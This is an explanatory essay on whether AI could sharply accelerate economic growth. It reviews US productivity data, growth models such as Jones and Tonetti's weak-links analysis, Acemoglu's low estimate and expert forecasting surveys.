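American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the bureau's first estimate of 3.6 per cent for the same quarter. The rise over a full year, 2.4 per cent, is more reliable because quarterly figures fluctuate and are revised.

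Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, but the faster growth began before ChatGPT existed. The mildest reading of Hassabis's claim, that output per head will double in ten years, would require growth of 7.2 per cent a year. Manufacturing output per hour has risen by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019, and it fell by 0.1 per cent over the latest year.

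Workers have received little of the recent gain. Hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year after inflation, and labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI is only one possible cause.

The European Central Bank (2024) calculated that output per hour in the euro area rose by just 0.9 per cent in total between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, compared with 6.7 per cent in the United States. Most of that gap opened before many firms used AI, and European firms could buy the same models, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason US productivity grew faster.

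Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated in November 2025 that generative AI might have raised US productivity by up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's release, based on how much time American workers said it saved them. That is roughly half a percentage point a year, which is more than steam added in Britain at its peak but much less than computing added in the late 1990s. It is an upper estimate because they relied on workers' own reports and assumed that workers used the saved time productively.

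An effect of this size is also hard to detect in the statistics. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. Over six years, the revision adds about as much to productivity as Bick and his colleagues attribute to AI.

Another approach is to compare occupations that AI affects a lot with those it affects little, but economists disagree about which these are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of AI's effect on occupations. Two are based on what people ask chatbots to do. The other three use experts' opinions, ChatGPT's own ratings or the skills listed in job advertisements, and they generally show AI affecting more work.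 The measures differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs seem most at risk.

### The productivity J-curve

National statistics may also understate productivity while firms are adapting to AI. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology needs a great deal of investment that official figures miss. Firms spend staff time on training, reorganising and cleaning up data. Statisticians count those hours but not the resulting improvements in how the firm works, so measured productivity at first falls below its true level. Later, these uncounted improvements help firms produce more, and measured productivity rises above its true level. On a graph, the dip and later rise form a J.

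For example, a firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units a day. If it moves five of them to redesigning the work, output drops to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the firm is building something valuable. If the new arrangement then lets all 100 workers make 110 units, measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent from its low point.

The three economists used companies' stock-market values to estimate the hidden investment that went with computers and software. After adjusting for it, they found that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than official figures showed. But share prices also reflect monopoly power and investors' enthusiasm, which would make the hidden investment seem larger than it was.

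The theory is plausible for AI, but its supporters could use it to explain away disappointing figures indefinitely unless they say when productivity should rise. A good test would follow firms that reorganise around AI and similar firms that don't. If the theory is right, the first group should spend more hours on training and redesign, have lower measured productivity for a few years, and then overtake the second. If a large company introduced AI at its branches in a random order, researchers could be sure that the results weren't due to better-run branches adopting it sooner.

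*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025) uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. It found that productivity tended to fall soon after firms adopted AI, but earlier adopters later grew faster. These firms used older kinds of AI, often with new machinery, so a chatbot or coding agent might cause a shorter dip. National productivity figures show no dip, which suggests that firms are not yet spending enough hours on reorganisation to hide a very large gain from AI.

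### The record of the forecasters

Most people who made forecasts about AI underestimated its progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

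Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

Specialists have also underestimated AI's effect on research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues discuss a repeated survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier from one round to the next.

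This record is a good reason not to dismiss fast forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show which methods work. Todd's examples also concern revenue and test scores, which can rise quickly while national productivity hardly changes. For instance, $100 billion is only about 0.3 per cent of American GDP.

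## Could AI make the whole economy grow many times faster?

In standard economic theory, AI could make the whole economy grow many times faster, but only if machines can do nearly all essential work, physical as well as mental. If people still have to do even a small part of it, that part can hold back the rest. In a survey of economists that ended in February 2026, the median forecast was growth of about 3.5 per cent a year if AI progressed very rapidly, far below the 30 per cent or more that "explosive growth" usually means.

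### Machines that pay for more machines

A business that doubles its machines without hiring anyone usually gets much less than double the output, because the same workers have to run them all. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Their owners could spend part of the extra output on more machines, and the economy would grow each year by

investment as a share of output / (value of capital / yearly output) − share of capital that wears out

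Jones and Tonetti (2026) use round figures for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Americans invest 20 per cent of output each year, their capital is worth 2.5 years' output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year. The capital stock therefore grows by 0.20/2.5 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year.

Replacing every worker with machines would therefore not be enough for explosive growth if the machines produced no more per dollar than capital does now. For the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year, people would have to invest 88 per cent of everything they made, or each dollar of capital would have to produce more than four times as much as it does now. Better technology could raise output per dollar that much, so the case for explosive growth also depends on AI that speeds up invention.

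### Ideas are getting harder to find

Economists often describe invention with this equation:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant. λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because the easy ones were found first. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δR^λ/A^(1−φ).

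In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported that ideas had become much harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the productivity of research halved roughly every 13 years. Eroom's law in drug research is an extreme case of the same problem. Jones and Tonetti used that work to set λ at 1 and φ at −2. With those values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, researchers must do eight times as much work to keep it growing at the same rate.

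The number of researchers has grown fast enough to keep the economy growing steadily, but it can't outgrow the population for ever. AI could remove this limit, because companies can use output to buy more AI researchers. Suppose output is proportional to A^θ, counting the extra machines that better ideas make worth buying, and research grows in line with output. Then growth speeds up if

Φ = λθ / (1 − φ) > 1

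If Φ is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the economy's ability to pay for extra research, and growth settles at a steady rate. For Φ to exceed 1 when λ is 1 and φ is −2, θ has to be more than 3, which means doubling the stock of ideas has to raise output more than eightfold.

In *Import AI 477*, the text of a lecture to the IMF, Clark (2026) accepts that research productivity has been falling for half a century but argues that AI has begun to change this. His examples include mathematical proofs, new drug candidates and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These are good evidence that AI can find ideas, but not that the ideas raise output enough to fund the search for the next ones, which are harder to find.

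### The forecasts of explosive growth

Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the world economy once worked in a similar way. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up over thousands of years. That feedback weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Davidson thought advanced AI could restore it, since companies can build more AI workers whenever they can afford them. He concluded that growth of 30 per cent a year was plausible this century.

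Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the best-known supporters of the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, reviewed the arguments for and against it while at Epoch AI. *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on Hear This Idea, defines explosive growth as a sustained rate at least ten times what rich countries are used to. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of explosive growth by 2100 are about even if someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour. They are uncertain mainly because regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling AI could get in the way. Their estimate covers about three quarters of a century, whereas Hassabis's claim concerns a single decade.

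Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, adds the cost of computing. In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on how much compute companies use to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. Running the AI workers takes additional compute. Investors look ahead and divide their money between chips, research and ordinary capital. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises, which funds more chips. *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that the model can produce growth of 30 per cent a year.

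GATE's result depends heavily on how much compute it would take to automate everything. Nobody knows that figure, so users can set it themselves. GATE also doesn't treat robots' hands separately, though more training compute may not improve them much. Under the standard settings, the recommended investment in AI was far higher than what companies invested in 2025. Either investors were missing an extraordinary opportunity, or they could see obstacles that the model leaves out.

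### Weak links

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that slow improvement in a few essential tasks could prevent this. Economists call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If it is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. If it is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

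Suppose a company's output depends equally on design and assembly, with an elasticity of 0.5. Then

output = 1 / (0.5/design + 0.5/assembly)

If the company starts with one unit of each, its output is 1. With ten times as much design, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes design unlimited, 0.5/design falls to zero and output reaches its maximum of 2. At this elasticity, the equation is the same as the speed-up formula for a project in which AI can accelerate half the work.

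The example assumes that the designers don't take up the remaining work. If they all moved to assembly and doubled the amount done, output would reach 4. How much a weak link limits output therefore depends partly on how quickly people can change jobs.

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes weak links matter more. About two thirds of American GDP goes to workers, and they suppose half of this share pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. If AI did all of this work in unlimited quantities, output would rise by less than a fifth.

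They also estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later growth in total factor productivity, because better machines were much more useful when they also took on more kinds of work.

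These estimates rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one over time. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The weak-links argument would still hold, but the dates in their forecasts deserve little confidence.

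Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their usual pace, and growth in output per person rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than on the old trend. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, nears 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so something outside the model would have to slow growth by then. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020, well above actual US growth since then, so even if the path is right, the dates are probably too early.

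The two futures differ so much because Φ is 0.95 in one and 2.06 in the other. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to steady growth of 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time, while a Φ of 0.90 leads to 9 per cent. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

### If machines could do every essential task

If robots can do the assembly too, the company in the design example can increase both inputs, and nothing in the equation stops output from rising. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their model growth explodes once machines can do every task. They differ from the optimists over how long the last tasks will take to automate, and they expect people to keep doing some of them for decades. Their examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, helping a confused dementia patient through the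 night and playing professional sport.

Robots might eventually learn to rewire a building, but better robots wouldn't change professional sport much, because people watch it to see other people play. A shortage of footballers doesn't stop anyone from building houses or curing diseases, though. If people spent more and more of their income on things only humans can provide, that would hold down measured growth, but they could still have vastly more of everything else.

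Even if AI automated nearly every task, the remaining ones could tightly limit output. Consider an economy in which people do every task until AI and robots take over 95 per cent of them and do those in unlimited quantities. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if none of the displaced workers move into the remaining 5 per cent of tasks, and 72-fold if they all do. The elevenfold rise that Hassabis's claim literally implies lies between the two, so it might not require complete automation. Without complete automation, though, tens of millions of people would have to learn new jobs within a few years.

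Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes these weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Jones in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones predicts. Progress in AI since 2024 supports his view on computer work, but the state of robotics in 2026 doesn't support it on physical work, since most humanoids are still used for entertainment, research or data collection.

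Jones has also helped to model much faster change. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three possible paths to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is growing by 15 per cent a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in 2030 is 32 per cent larger than it would be without AI in the extreme scenario, 8.3 per cent larger in the "substantial" one and 1.6 per cent in the "modest" one. These figures follow from assumptions about how fast AI improves, and Korinek and colleagues don't present them as forecasts.

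Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI's capabilities but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth would need all of the following:

- automation that spreads quickly through the whole economy
- continued heavy spending on the things that machines make
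- enough buyers for the output, and firms willing to invest
- no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value
- AI that automates research and so makes technology improve explosively

The spending condition is probably the hardest to meet. When a product gets much cheaper, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less and less to GDP. Weak links also shrink the gains to GDP from further improvements.

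Moll and Imas have bet that growth in American output per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, because growth could reach 12 per cent and still be below that limit. They quote Amodei as saying AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Ten years at those rates would multiply output by between 2.6 and 4. That is more than a doubling in a decade, the mildest reading of "ten times the Industrial Revolution", but far less than an elevenfold increase.

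### Acemoglu's small number

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect came from Daron Acemoglu in 2024. His method was

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He estimated from early trials of tools such as ChatGPT that AI would cut the cost of each task by about 14.4 per cent on average. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. He lowered this to about 0.55 per cent because he expected AI to help less with harder tasks.

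Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs, according to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. But the formula can't produce explosive growth with any realistic inputs, because it counts only savings on today's work and leaves out new inventions. Even if AI affected every task, a saving of 14 per cent would raise productivity by only about 14 per cent. The formula was a reasonable way to estimate the effect of the AI of 2023, but it is little use for estimating the effect of AGI.

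In June 2026, Acemoglu still gave the 0.55 per cent figure when he spoke to Lichtenberg (2026) for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. So he disagrees with Hassabis about whether AGI is coming soon, but not necessarily about how much it could do.

A month later his view had shifted a little. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports him saying that the acceleration in AI from late 2025 had surprised him, and that AI could "definitely" do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years. That is about twice the share in his 2024 estimate. If the cost saving per task is the same as in that estimate, productivity would rise by about 1.4 per cent over the decade. In October he wrote in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) that current models undoubtedly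 had impressive capabilities, but that the laboratories might be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

His signature on "We Must Act Now" therefore doesn't mean he expects explosive growth. According to his account, quoted by the economist Noah Smith on the blog Noahpinion, he felt unable to sign the first version and helped revise it. He cared most about the ending, which calls for institutions to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". He has advocated this for over a decade.

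Smith refused to sign because the statement named no specific policies, and he didn't want to seem to endorse whatever its organisers might propose later. He opposes steering AI partly because nobody can predict whether an invention will replace workers or make them more useful. He gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who predicted that machines would soon replace radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them and paid them better. Smith also thinks Acemoglu got his low estimate by arbitrarily leaving out parts of his own model.

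### Medicines, robots and total output

Faster drug development would add little to total output. The world spends roughly $1.7 trillion a year on medicines, about 1.5 per cent of its output. If ten times as many new medicines led people to buy ten times as much medicine by value, without buying less of anything else, output would be about 13.5 per cent larger. Over a decade, that would add about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. The true gain would probably be much smaller, because new drugs often replace old ones and patients can take only so many.

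Healthier people can also work more. If better drugs let people work 3 per cent more hours, output would rise by about 2 per cent, since labour receives around two thirds of GDP.

Robots matter more because physical work makes up far more of the economy. If half of workers' earnings come from jobs they could do at a computer, the other half, about a third of GDP, comes from jobs that require manual work or someone physically present. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how much total output would rise if each item became free and unlimited while everything else stayed the same.

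| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of output | Rise if elasticity is 0.3 | Rise if elasticity is 0.5 | Rise if elasticity is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work done at a computer | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All human work | 67% | 60% | 200% | 2,600% |

Only the bottom right corner shows a gain of 1,000 per cent, which is an elevenfold rise. But the bottom row understates what robots could do. Once machines do all human work, the remaining limits are buildings, equipment, energy and materials, and robots could build or extract more of those. AI that works only at a computer would still depend on people for that construction and extraction.

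The table also understates the value of medicine, because output doesn't include the value of living longer. In 2006 the economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans, more than three times the country's yearly output at the time. They based this on how much people will spend, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. Such estimates are rough, but they are so large that faster cures could be among AI's greatest benefits even if GDP hardly changed.

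### What economists and forecasters expect

Published forecasts vary enormously. Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Karger and colleagues cite a forecast based on a University of Pennsylvania budget model, in which AI makes GDP only 1.5 per cent larger in total by 2035. They also cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year after AGI.

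The most detailed survey of expert opinion, by Karger and colleagues, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave their overall forecast for American GDP growth, and separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as a person.

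| Group | Expected growth, 2025–29 | Expected growth, 2045–49 | Growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile forecasts in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Even if it happens, growth at their median rate would make the economy only about 41 per cent larger in a decade. The AI experts' median implies about 68 per cent, still less than a doubling. A minority of the AI experts expected growth well above 10 per cent a year.

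These medians are strong evidence that explosive growth is not the mainstream view, but weaker evidence that it won't happen. Only about 3 per cent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, although adjusting for this changed the growth forecasts only modestly. The survey also ended before much of the progress that surprised Acemoglu, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. But the economists' caution about growth fits what has happened so far. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues did most of their analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) in June, and still found only small effects on national productivity.

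Other surveys also find more uncertainty than excitement. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that panels of leading American and European economists gave similar answers when asked whether AI would substantially raise growth. Karger and colleagues report that most economists on an American panel agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The public may expect more. When Korinek and colleagues asked American adults about AI's future, the median answers matched the researchers' "substantial" scenario, in which AI adds about 8 per cent to GDP by 2030.

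Karger and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of long-run growth for the same level of AI progress, and found that most of the disagreement remained. Two experts could therefore agree that AGI had arrived and still disagree about whether the economy would grow by 3 per cent a year or 10. This counts against the explanation in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the range of forecasts largely to different expectations of AI progress, since AI researchers tend to expect AGI and most economists don't. Cunningham has made an argument similar to the paper's.
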